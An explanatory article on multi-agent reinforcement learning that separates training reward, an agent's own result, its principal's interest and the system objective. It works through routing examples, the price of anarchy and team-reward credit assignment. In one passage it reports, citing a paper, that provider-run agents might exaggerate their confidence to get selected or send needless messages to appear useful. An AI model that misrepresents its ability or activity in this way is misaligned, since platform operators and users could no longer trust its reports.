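# Individual reward and system-wide goals in multi-agent learning

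## What an agent's reward, its own result and the system's goal are

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. They may drive cars, time traffic lights, move robots around a warehouse or make bookings for users. Because they share the roads or the booking slots, each agent's actions affect how the others fare. The arrangement that works best for the group sometimes leaves one agent with a worse result than it could have had, as when a car takes a longer road so that the shorter one keeps moving. Whether that is a loss, and to whom, depends on what one measures. Researchers use "reward", "utility" and "goal" for several different quantities, so these quantities need separate names.

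### How one agent learns

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every situation the agent can meet. Reinforcement learning starts from a poor policy, often a random one, and improves it by repeating a loop, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes. The agent observes the state of the environment and its policy selects an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which a learning algorithm uses to change the policy. In a small problem, the policy can be a table with a row for every state. In a large one, it is usually a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

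The algorithm is designed to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a corridor of three cells in which entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, an attempted step succeeds four times in five, and γ is 0.9. Under the best policy, the expected return is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the far one. The first step out of the far cell gives no reward, but it is still the right step because it leads to the later reward. A policy can therefore accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later and still maximize the return.

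The designer chooses the reward, which need not measure a benefit to anyone. The same algorithm that shortens a car's trips would maximise its left turns if the reward counted those instead.

### When several agents learn at once

For several agents the standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game:

G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ)

N is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Rᵢ is agent i's reward, which also depends on everyone's actions, and γ is again the discount factor. Garrido-Merchán points out that this differs from the single-agent case only in that the action is now a combination of actions and the reward is a list with one entry per agent. The agents' learned policies together form the joint policy, and every agent's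 return depends on all of it.

Because of this dependence, an agent's best policy can change as the other agents learn. Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent whose companions keep to fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with the companions as part of the environment. This result no longer applies once the others learn too. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to an agent that always plays rock, but stops being the best reply once that agent's policy shifts, even though the rules stay the same. Likewise, a side street that was the quickest route on Monday fills up once other cars learn to use it. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that a reward function that produces cooperation at iteration 1,000 of training may produce defection at iteration 2,000. Those figures are only illustrative, but they show that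 writing down the reward functions does not settle how the agents will end up behaving. Having several agents also raises the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each one's actions contributed to a shared outcome.

The reward functions still matter a great deal. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather scattered resources, with a small penalty for every step. If both receive the same reward whenever either picks something up, the best joint policy is to divide the field between them and finish quickly. If the field and possible moves stay the same but each agent is rewarded only for what it collects itself, the best policy for one agent can be to go for the items near the other first and take everything, even though the job then takes longer.

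### Four measures of one car's trip

Four things are easy to confuse. The *training reward* is the number the designer chose for the learning algorithm to increase. An agent's *own result* is how well it does on some local measure, such as its travel time, whether or not that measure is used in its training. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, whose interests can include things that the car's sensors don't record. The *system objective* is what the designer wants the whole group to achieve. The designer must choose this too, and can aim for the highest sum of all agents' returns, the highest return for the worst-off agent, or a compromise between them, as *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does with a single adjustable parameter.

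Suppose an automated car with one passenger can take either of two roads, and the system's goal is to minimise the total travel time of all cars. At three in the morning, the fast road takes 10 minutes, the slow road takes 14, and there is nobody to delay. The fast road is best for the car, the passenger and the total, so it makes no difference whether the designer trained the car to minimise its own travel time or everybody's. At half past eight, the fast road still takes this car 10 minutes, but using it delays the cars behind by a total of 8 minutes. The slow road still takes 14 minutes and delays nobody, so it is better for the total, but the passenger needs to reach a departure gate that closes in 12 minutes.

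| Measure at half past eight | Fast road | Slow road |
|---|---|---|
| Own result: the car's travel time | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| System objective: time the trip adds to the total | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Training reward, if based on the car's own time | −10 | −14 |
| Training reward, if based on the total | −18 | −14 |
| Principal's interest: the flight | caught | missed |

A car trained on its own time takes the fast road, and a car trained on the total time takes the slow one. Whether the second car makes a sacrifice depends on the measure. Its training reward is better on the slow road (−14 rather than −18), so by that measure it gives up nothing. Its own result is 4 minutes worse, and its passenger misses a flight. If the passenger had a free morning, those 4 minutes would hardly matter, but the car's own result would be just as bad. If the principal is instead a company that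 owns every car on both roads, its interest is close to the system objective, and the slow trip saves it 4 minutes.

The gap between an agent's reward and the good of the whole also appears in simulations. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) separately measures an agent's reward, its principal's reward and social welfare, which is the sum of the two. When the agent learned from its own rewards alone, it learned to favour a fast action that let pollution build up, and welfare stayed low until the experimenters introduced a subsidy. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated agents competed for a limited supply of computing power. Agents told to put the quality of their own task first asked for so much that the system kept cutting back what it supplied. Telling agents to put the system's rules first, or to combine the two aims, raised efficiency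 but did not end the cutbacks. The experiment varied the prompts and not the training, so it is evidence about how far a stated goal, rather than a training reward, changes behaviour.

A principal's interests can also conflict with the goal of the system it takes part in. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers platforms where different providers operate the agents. An agent that serves its provider's private interest might avoid difficult tasks, exaggerate its confidence so that the platform selects it, or send unnecessary messages to appear useful. The paper presents these as behaviours to expect if nobody manages the incentives. In such a case, the agent's training reward may match its principal's interest perfectly, and the system does worse on its objective because of that match.

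### Team and individual reward, team and individual utility

Research on agents with several objectives, such as time and money, uses another vocabulary. The reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and a utility function turns the list into a single number that reflects how much the user values each entry. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, classify these problems by reward and by utility. Either all agents receive the same reward list (team reward) or each receives its own (individual reward). The agents may all serve one interest (team utility), each may serve a different one (individual utility), or an outside party may weigh everybody's utilities together (social choice). In the terms used for the car, an individual reward list records the agent's own result, and the utility function represents its principal's interest.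 With only one objective, team reward means one training reward that every agent receives unchanged.

Team reward with team utility applies to agents that all work for one company, or to a football team. In principle, one controller could choose every agent's action, but six agents with ten actions each already have a million possible combinations.

To illustrate team reward with individual utility, Rădulescu and colleagues imagine a group of friends who let software agents, one for each friend, choose their holiday. The friends all get the same hotel, hours of sun and number of nearby museums, but one who came for the museums can still do badly out of a week on the beach that the others enjoy.

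Their example of individual reward with individual utility has two commuters choosing between a taxi and a train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and two people who share it pay 10 each. The train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. Suppose a hurried commuter treats one unit of money as equal to one minute, and a thrifty one treats it as equal to five minutes. The hurried commuter's combined burden, in minutes, is 20 in a shared taxi, 30 in a taxi alone and 35 on the train, so the taxi is better whatever the other commuter does. The thrifty commuter's totals are 60, 110 and 55, so the train is always better.

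Researchers disagree about the remaining pairing without social choice, individual reward with team utility. Rădulescu and colleagues call it "not realistic", because one utility function applied to different lists still yields different utilities, so the agents' interests can conflict. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an existing line of research and names a method for it. The two papers seem to mean different things by "utility". The objection is sound if utility means what each agent ends up with. But it is ordinary for a delivery company to keep separate figures for every van and judge the fleet by one formula, and one van's figures can then get worse while the company's score improves.

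Under social choice, an outside party does the weighing. For team reward, Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a government that sets the terms of road-maintenance tenders to balance traffic delays against cost. For individual reward, their example is an auction, whose organiser may consider both the quality of the winning bids and whether the payments are fair to the bidders.

In software, what an agent is rewarded for can be a setting. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test environments, includes a beach where each agent is a tourist who picks a section. In one mode, an agent's reward depends on the crowding and mix of visitors in its own section, and in the other it is the sum of those scores over the whole beach. The collection's route-choice environment, in which self-interested drivers weigh time against money, offers only individual reward.

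### Equilibrium, optimum and efficiency

In a *selfish equilibrium*, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve its own result by changing only its own behaviour. The *system optimum* is the feasible joint policy that scores best on the system objective. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no feasible alternative makes some agent better off without making another worse off.

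The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between an agent's reward, its own result and the system's goal. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two agents each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a total of 2. If the system's goal is to maximize the total, the best outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto efficient, including those that leave one agent with 0, so Pareto efficiency does not measure fairness.

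Whether a state is an equilibrium also depends on the measure. Suppose every car in a city trains on total travel time and the joint policy has reached the system optimum. This optimum is an equilibrium by training reward, because no car can shorten the total by changing its route alone. But a car on a slow road might cut its own travel time by switching to a fast one, and if so, the optimum is not an equilibrium by the cars' own results.

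In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from the equilibrium to the optimum raises both agents from 1 to 3. For the two commuters, such a move can leave one worse off. Left to themselves, the hurried commuter takes the taxi and the thrifty one takes the train, with burdens of 30 and 55, and that outcome is already Pareto efficient. If the system objective is the least total travel time, the optimum puts both in the taxi and cuts the total from 40 minutes to 20. The hurried commuter's burden falls to 20, but the thrifty one's rises to 60 despite arriving 20 minutes sooner.

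## When the best outcome for the whole leaves one agent worse off

The thrifty commuter loses out at the system optimum because that commuter values money so much more than time. People with identical tastes can face the same kind of loss if each person's choice slows the others down. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces this problem back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Pigou's example had two roads between the same two places. A version with 120 drivers is small enough to work out by hand.

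### The two-road example

Every morning, 120 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same town centre by one of two roads. The long road always takes 70 minutes. The short road takes n/2 minutes when n drivers use it. Each driver's result is the length of their own trip, and the system objective is to minimise total travel time.

If everyone takes the short road, the trip takes 60 minutes. That is still 10 minutes less than the long road, so nobody has a reason to switch. This is the selfish equilibrium, and the total travel time is 120 × 60 = 7,200 minutes.

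Now move one driver to the long road. That driver's trip gets 10 minutes longer, but the other 119 drivers save half a minute each, or 59.5 minutes between them, so the total falls by 49.5. Moving a second driver saves 48.5 minutes, and the saving keeps shrinking by a minute each time. The fiftieth move saves half a minute and a fifty-first would add half a minute, so the best number to move is 50. Algebra gives the same answer. With n drivers on the short road, the total is

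n × n/2 + 70 × (120 − n) = n²/2 − 70n + 8,400

which is smallest when n is 70.

At the system optimum, 70 drivers take the short road in 35 minutes and 50 take the long road in 70 minutes. The total is 2,450 + 3,500 = 5,950 minutes. Compared with the equilibrium, each driver on the short road saves 25 minutes and each driver on the long road loses 10, so the group saves 1,750 − 500 = 1,250 minutes. The total is the same whichever 50 drivers take the long road, and whether it would be fair to send the same 50 every morning is a separate question.

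### The loss depends on the comparison

The loss is ten minutes compared with a morning when everyone acts selfishly, but other comparisons give other figures. Suppose that before the drivers had routing software, 100 of them took the short road and 20 took the long one out of habit, and the short road then took 50 minutes.

| A long-road driver's 70 minutes, compared with | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
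| The selfish equilibrium | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Switching to the short road alone | 35.5 minutes | 34.5 minutes |
| Before the software, for a driver who used the short road | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Before the software, for a driver who used the long road | 70 minutes | none |

Any one of the fifty drivers could save the 34.5 minutes by switching to the short road while everyone else stays put, since that road would then carry 71 cars. This saving gives each driver a reason to switch, but they can't all get it, because the short road would take 60 minutes again if they all switched.

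The choice matters in experiments too. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and compared travel times before and after automated cars replaced 40% of the human drivers. In one experiment, they trained a tenth of the automated cars, those whose routes most affected traffic, on a reward that also counted the delay to others. The remaining automated cars learned from their own travel time alone. The first group's trips became 0.18% longer, a negligible loss, but the others' became 4.21% shorter, so the first group did noticeably worse by comparison. When the experimenters picked the tenth at random, the two groups' trips became 3.45% and 3.78% shorter, so most of the wider gap seems to come from which cars they picked.

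Transport researchers often use ratios instead of minutes. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*. In the two-road example, the slowest trip at the optimum takes 2 times as long as the quickest one and 1.17 times as long as a trip at the equilibrium. The average trip, 49.6 minutes, takes 1.42 times as long as the quickest. They prove that the average-to-quickest ratio never exceeds the slowest-to-quickest ratio. All three ratios are correct, but the same fifty drivers can look 17% or 100% worse off depending on which one a report gives.

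### Why removing the loss costs somebody else

If the system objective improves whenever one agent's result improves and nobody else's gets worse, then every system optimum is Pareto efficient. A feasible joint policy that made at least one agent better off and none worse off than at the optimum would score better on the objective, which is impossible. Total travel time meets this condition, as does any weighted sum that gives every agent a positive weight.

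Removing one agent's loss at the optimum therefore makes someone else worse off. If one driver moves from the long road to the short road, that driver saves 34.5 minutes, but the 70 drivers already there lose half a minute each, or 35 minutes in all.

The argument covers only feasible alternatives, so a new road could still remove the loss without making anyone else worse off. It also fails for some objectives. Suppose one of the 120 vehicles is a lorry too tall for the short road, and the objective counts only the longest trip. The lorry needs 70 minutes whatever the others do. A system that made the other 119 drivers wait five minutes before setting off would score just as well, even though the delay would help nobody.

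A Pareto-efficient optimum can still leave some agents worse off than they were at the equilibrium. In the two-road example, the equilibrium is also Pareto efficient, because every other arrangement gives somebody a 70-minute trip instead of a 60-minute one. Moving to the optimum therefore shortens some drivers' trips and lengthens others'. Payments could leave everyone better off, because the gains are three and a half times the losses. Taking turns, the remedy in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025), could also leave everyone better off.

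There can also be more than one optimum, and they can differ in who loses relative to the equilibrium, or in whether anyone does. Su and colleagues show this by joining two small two-road networks end to end. With two copies of the 120-driver example, every driver needs 120 minutes at the equilibrium. One optimum sends the same fifty drivers down both long roads, which takes them 140 minutes. Another sends fifty drivers down the first long road and a different fifty down the second, so those hundred drivers need 105 minutes each and the other twenty need 70. The total is 11,900 minutes in both cases, but under the second plan every driver's trip is shorter than at the equilibrium. Because the totals are equal, switching from the first plan to the second still makes some drivers worse off. Fifty drivers who would have had short roads all the way now need 105 minutes instead of 70.

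### A loss does not show that the system is at its optimum

The reverse inference fails. A car that spends 70 minutes on the long road could belong to any of these joint policies:

| Cars on the short road | Cars on the long road | Total time | Change in total if one more car takes the short road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 5,950 minutes | +0.5 minutes |
| 40 | 80 | 6,400 minutes | −29.5 minutes |
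| 0 | 120 | 8,400 minutes | −69.5 minutes |

In the last row, training has gone wrong. All 120 cars have learned to avoid the short road, so each takes 10 minutes longer than at the equilibrium. The middle row is harder to diagnose because its total travel time is lower than the equilibrium's. It is also Pareto efficient, since any car that joined the short road would slow the 40 already there. Yet the total would fall by 450 minutes if 30 of the long-road cars switched. Pareto efficiency is therefore not enough to show that an agent's loss is part of the system optimum.

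An outcome is best for the whole if no feasible joint policy scores better on the same objective in the same environment. For roads, this can be checked using the marginal cost of a trip, which is the trip's own time plus the delay it causes to others. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) states that traffic is at its optimum when every route in use has the same marginal cost and no other route between the same places has a lower one. On the short road, a trip takes n/2 minutes and delays the n drivers there by about half a minute each, so its marginal cost is about n. On the long road, the marginal cost is always 70. The two are equal when 70 drivers use the short road, but in the middle row of the table they are 40 and 70.

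This shortcut relies on the total time spent on each road being a convex function of its traffic, meaning that each extra car adds at least as much to the total as the one before. Many tasks that agents learn lack this property, so checking one agent at a time can miss an improvement. If two robots both ignore a table that takes two to lift, neither can improve the outcome alone, but they could by lifting it together. Failing to find a better joint policy therefore proves little about whether the current one is optimal, unless the current policy reaches a best possible score that someone has calculated.

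In practice, researchers often use a good benchmark instead of a calculated optimum. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, treat agents as fully cooperative if their total reward matches that of agents trained to maximise the sum. In one of their games, up to seven agents pick apples, which regrow only while some are left in the patch. Agents trained on their own harvest did well in groups of two to four, but in groups of five to seven they stripped the patches bare and all ended up worse off. An agent with few apples in such a group has lost a great deal without any benefit to the group. The benchmark can also be too low, because agents trained on the sum sometimes learn to do very little, so matching it is weaker evidence than matching a calculated optimum.

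Psarou and colleagues' traffic simulations contain a similar case. Their training reward has a social weight, β, which multiplies a car's effect on others. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 improved human drivers' travel times by 0.1 percentage points but worsened the automated cars' times by 1.3 points and the average over all vehicles by 0.5 points.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst selfish equilibrium divided by the total cost at the system optimum. The ratio uses the worst equilibrium because some systems have several. In the two-road example it is 7,200 / 5,950, or about 1.21, so selfish drivers spend 21% more total time on the road than they would at the optimum.

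Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when the delay on every road grows linearly with traffic, whatever the layout of the network. One proof starts with a single road that carries x drivers at the equilibrium and y at the optimum, so that its delay is a + bx at the equilibrium and a + by at the optimum.

1. Freeze all delays at their equilibrium values. Everyone is already on a quickest route, so moving the drivers to their optimal routes cannot lower the total. In the example, the frozen delays are 60 and 70 minutes, and the optimal routes would cost 7,700 minutes instead of 7,200.
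2. Now let the delays adjust. On each road this changes the total by b × y × (x − y). In the example, that is 0.5 × 70 × 50 = 1,750 minutes, which brings 7,700 down to the true optimum of 5,950.
3. Because y × (x − y) is never more than x²/4, the adjustment is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, here 1,800 minutes.
4. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of itself, which makes it at most 4/3 of the optimal total.

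Roughgarden and Tardos assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. For a limited number of drivers, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) reports that the bound is still 4/3 if everyone picks one road from the same set, as the 120 drivers do, but 5/2 in general networks. The bound is also higher when delays rise more steeply with traffic. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), it is about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 1.90 for cubic ones, and there is no bound if delays grow towards infinity as a road reaches its capacity.

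A high price of anarchy does not mean that individuals have to give up a lot. Keep the 120 drivers and the short road, and change only the time on the long road:

| Time on the long road | Drivers on it at the optimum | Loss for each, against the equilibrium | Gain for each other driver | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 | none | 30 minutes | 1.33 |
| 70 minutes | 50 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.21 |
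| 100 minutes | 20 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.03 |
| 118 minutes | 2 | 58 minutes | 1 minute | 1.0003 |

In the top row, the ratio is as high as linear delays allow, yet nobody is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) use a case like this in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. In the bottom row, two drivers lose almost an hour each so that the other 118 can save a minute each, and the group's total travel time falls by two minutes. Roughgarden, in *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, calls such drivers "martyrs" and proves that with linear delays nobody's trip can take more than twice as long at the optimum as at the equilibrium, a limit the bottom row nearly reaches.

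The ratio also depends on the system objective. If the goal were to minimize the longest trip, the selfish plan would be best for the original 120 drivers, with a longest trip of 60 minutes, and the price of anarchy would be 1. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) cites a proof that, across networks, the price of anarchy for this objective has no upper limit, even with linear delays. Adding up minutes assumes that a minute is worth the same to everyone. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) tested such assumptions on 14,178 simulated trips in Zurich and found that the road toll at which traffic looked least efficient depended on how the researchers compared different people's costs.

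### Estimates for real cities

Youn and colleagues calculated the equilibrium and the optimum on maps of main roads. The ratio between the two peaked at about 1.30 in Boston, 1.28 in New York and 1.24 in London. These are high estimates for a whole city, because each calculation sent all the traffic from one starting point to one destination, and the figures are for the worst traffic volume. The Boston peak came with 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common.

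*Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) used mobile phone records to estimate where people travel in the morning peak. In Boston, the average trip took 27.5 minutes at the equilibrium and 26.2 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.05. The ratios for Porto, Lisbon, Rio de Janeiro and the San Francisco Bay Area were between 1.06 and 1.08. More drivers gained than lost at the optimum, but the average saving was one to three minutes. These figures are a better guide to ordinary commuting than the single-route peaks, though they too come from a traffic model, not from a city that has tried the optimum.

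In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used sensors to track students' journeys to school in Singapore and reported a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. They divided the recorded travel times by the best times Google's route planner offered. Those are the best times for one traveller in the existing traffic, whereas a system optimum would reroute everybody and change the traffic. The ratio is therefore more a measure of how well the students chose their routes than of how much time coordination could save.

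### When there is no conflict

In the two-road example, the conflict depends on the number of drivers. With 70 or fewer, both the equilibrium and the optimum put everyone on the short road, so nobody is worse off at the optimum. With 71 to 139, the optimum sends some drivers to the long road, where their trips take longer than at the equilibrium. With 140 or more, every trip takes 70 minutes at the equilibrium. The optimum cuts this to 35 minutes for 70 drivers, while the others still take 70 minutes, so nobody is worse off.

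The price of anarchy reaches 4/3 at 140 drivers and then falls, to about 1.03 at 1,400. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) describes a similar pattern in studies of real networks, where the ratio stays far below the theoretical limits and returns to 1 in heavy congestion. But *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs a network in which the ratio stays clearly above 1 at every level of traffic. Even when the ratio is near 1, individual drivers can still gain by departing from the optimum. With 1,400 drivers at the optimum, each of the 1,330 on the long road could save 34.5 minutes by being the only one to switch.

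The equilibrium and the optimum also coincide when every road's delay is proportional to its traffic. If n drivers take n/2 minutes on one road and n minutes on the other, 120 selfish drivers split 80 to 40 and everyone needs 40 minutes. A trip's marginal contribution to total travel time is twice its own duration on both roads, so the quickest route for the driver also adds the least to the total.

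Roughgarden and Tardos describe a network in which a new road makes every driver's trip longer. Drivers can take either of two routes. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another whose travel time is proportional to the share of traffic using it, reaching an hour if everyone does. Drivers split evenly and need an hour and a half, which is both the equilibrium and the optimum. A new shortcut then links the two congested stretches and takes no time to cross. At the new equilibrium, all drivers use the shortcut and need two hours, although they would all be better off if they all ignored it. In a simulation of Boston traffic, Youn and colleagues found six streets, out of 246, whose closure would shorten selfish drivers' trips.

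## Training every agent on the same team reward

Closing a street can change what selfish drivers do. If the drivers are learning agents, a designer can change their training reward instead. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which individual rewards would produce a high score for the whole system once each agent had learned to pursue its own reward. They wanted to rule out outcomes such as Braess's paradox, in which adding a shortcut slows every driver down. They also noted that designers have more freedom than lawmakers, because lawmakers have to add incentives on top of whatever people already care about, while a learning agent has no aims until somebody writes its reward.

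The simplest design is a team reward equal to the system's score.

### The conflict on paper

In the two-road example, a team reward gives every car −5,950 at the system optimum. If a car on the long road switched to save itself time, every car's reward would fall to −5,950.5.

The fifty passengers on the long road still spend 70 minutes there. The team reward has only removed their cars' reason to leave it.

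A team reward also doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the optimum. Some worse joint policies are equilibria under that reward too. For example, if two robots both ignore a table that takes two to lift, neither can increase the reward by trying to lift it alone. And the agents have to find the optimum by trial and error, using a single number that reflects all of their actions.

### How little one agent's actions show in the score

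Suppose training has just begun and each of the 120 cars picks a road by tossing a coin. About 60 end up on the short road, ten fewer than is optimal, so a car that takes the short road lowers the total by 10 minutes on average. But the total also varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of about 59 minutes, mostly because of the other 119 cars' coin tosses. A car that compared its short-road mornings with its long-road ones would need roughly 550 mornings to tell the 10-minute difference from chance, even if the other cars didn't change their behaviour in the meantime.

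If the car learned from its own travel time, it could tell which road is faster after two mornings, because one takes about 30 minutes and the other about 70. But this much clearer signal leads to the selfish equilibrium.

The general rule follows because the variances of independent quantities add. If n agents act independently and each contributes the same variance v to the team's score, the total variance is nv, and one agent's actions explain 1/n of it, which is 10% for ten agents and 1% for a hundred. For the coin-tossing cars the share is about 0.7%, slightly less than 1/120, because the effect of one car depends a little on what the others do. The rule does not hold when some agents matter more than others. For example, the actions of an agent that assigns everybody's work will explain far more than 1/n of the variance.

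Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the corresponding formula for policy-gradient algorithms, which estimate from sampled runs how to adjust a policy so that its expected reward goes up. The variance of one agent's estimate is approximately

σ²(own actions) + (n − 1) × σ²(each other agent's actions)

As the team grows, a designer therefore has to collect more runs per update to keep the error constant. Yang and Liu measured the effect in a game simple enough that the exact gradient is known. Each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources, and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance of the gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

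This noise does not push learning in the wrong direction, because the other agents' random choices are unrelated to an agent's own and their effects cancel out over enough runs. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe a team reward as following the right gradient but including the randomness of every other agent. They trained small language models on school mathematics problems. Each agent wrote an answer, a router picked one, and every agent received the grade for that answer. With nine agents and a router that picks at random, an agent's reward depends on another agent's answer eight times out of nine.

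With three agents, this did no visible harm. Team reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, while two signals built to isolate each agent's contribution raised it by 3.3 and 3.4 points. The differences between team reward and these signals are too small to separate from chance. With nine agents, team reward still raised accuracy by 2.8 points at the learning rate used for the three-agent teams. When Ben-Gal and Tong doubled that rate, four of the ten agents learning from the team reward ended more than five points below an untrained model, while none of those learning from an estimate of their own contribution did. With noise of this kind, a team must therefore learn in smaller steps or risk performing worse than it did before training.

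The problem can appear in small teams. Yang and Liu also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers, using two versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update. With two agents, both versions did about as well as Yang and Liu's own method. With five, they scored about −22 and −23 against −11, and with ten about −29 each against −10, despite training for two and a half times as many episodes. Some of that gap must come from the extra information in Yang and Liu's method, which uses a queueing model to give each agent a direction to move in. But the method also had this information with two agents, and it made little difference there.

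### Agents that stop contributing

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes, and when one central learner controlled both, sometimes only one agent was active and the other did almost nothing. In their explanation, once one agent has a useful policy, the other's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers the team's reward. They compared this to two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots are on average a worse use of the ball, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

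Giving up may well be the best thing the weaker player can do for the team at that moment. It hurts the team later, because a player who doesn't shoot can't find out that practice would have given the team two scorers.

*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 paper on testing self-driving cars, uses "laziness" for a slightly different failure, in which badly behaving agents collect positive rewards because their teammates behave well. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever an agent did before a reward arrived, so if the team keeps succeeding while one agent stands still, the algorithm reinforces standing still.

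When an agent trained on a pure team reward idles, it does so because it has not learned how much its work adds to the team's score. This differs from free-riding among people, where a colleague who leaves the work to others saves effort. The agent's reward does not count effort, so it gains nothing by idling, and if its work would raise the score, working would also raise its own reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the same explanation, saying that an agent may grow complacent if it cannot tell how much it contributed to the joint reward.

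Laziness makes it harder to recognise when an agent is sacrificing its own result for the team. If ten warehouse robots are all rewarded for the number of parcels the team delivers, one that waits in a corner all day and delivers none earns as much reward as the others. It may be keeping a narrow aisle clear, in which case its low individual result is part of the optimum, or it may never have learned to carry a parcel. The team's score looks the same either way. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) point out that a team can solve its task while some members contribute nothing, so success does not show that every agent has learned to cooperate. Putting the idle robot to work and seeing whether deliveries go up would show which is the case.

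### Safe choices while partners are still learning

A team reward can also lead agents away from a joint policy that would be better for all of them. Agents try random actions while they learn, and their teammates have to cope with this. Sunehag and colleagues cite Claus and Boutilier, who found in 1998 that agents learning independently could not distinguish a teammate's exploratory actions from chance events in the environment. The agents failed even though there were only two of them, each had three actions, and the situation never changed.

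A small example, with made-up scores, shows how this happens. Two robots are clearing a room, and each can lift the table, carry chairs or sweep. They receive the same team reward:

| | Partner lifts the table | Partner carries chairs | Partner sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift the table** | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| **Carry chairs** | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Sweep** | −5 | 4 | 4 |

Lifting together earns the highest reward. But early in training, the partner picks each action a third of the time, so lifting scores (10 − 5 − 5)/3 = 0 on average, while carrying chairs or sweeping scores (−5 + 4 + 4)/3 = 1. Lifting is the better choice only if the partner lifts more than three-eighths of the time. Both robots therefore learn to leave the table alone, and the less often they lift, the lower the average reward for lifting becomes. They settle on a reward of 4, although lifting together would earn 10.

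The robots in this table have no conflict of interest, since they always receive the same reward. They miss the best outcome because it depends on a partner that is not yet reliable. Many useful sacrifices have the same problem. For example, a robot that holds a door open gives up its own deliveries, but this does not raise the team's score until the other robots have learned to go through.

### Teams that learned from one score anyway

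For years, the usual response to these problems was to estimate each agent's contribution, with difference rewards or by splitting the team's value into one part per agent. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on the team reward alone and matched these specialised methods on the same tasks in StarCraft, a strategy game in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. Baker and colleagues (2019) had earlier trained teams to play hide-and-seek on a team reward, and the agents developed a division of labour. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Avalon-M1*.

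The agents shared the parameters of one policy in hide-and-seek and in the PPO teams that Zarov and colleagues describe. This probably helps a good deal, because if all footballers run the same network, whatever one discovers is available to all, and there is no weaker player whose learning can stall. Sunehag and colleagues recommended sharing parameters for this reason. The agents can still behave differently, since each sees a different part of the field, and the designer can also give each a label for its role.

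The StarCraft results show that a team reward can be enough, but not that it usually is, since the same algorithm fell far behind in Yang and Liu's server task with only five agents.

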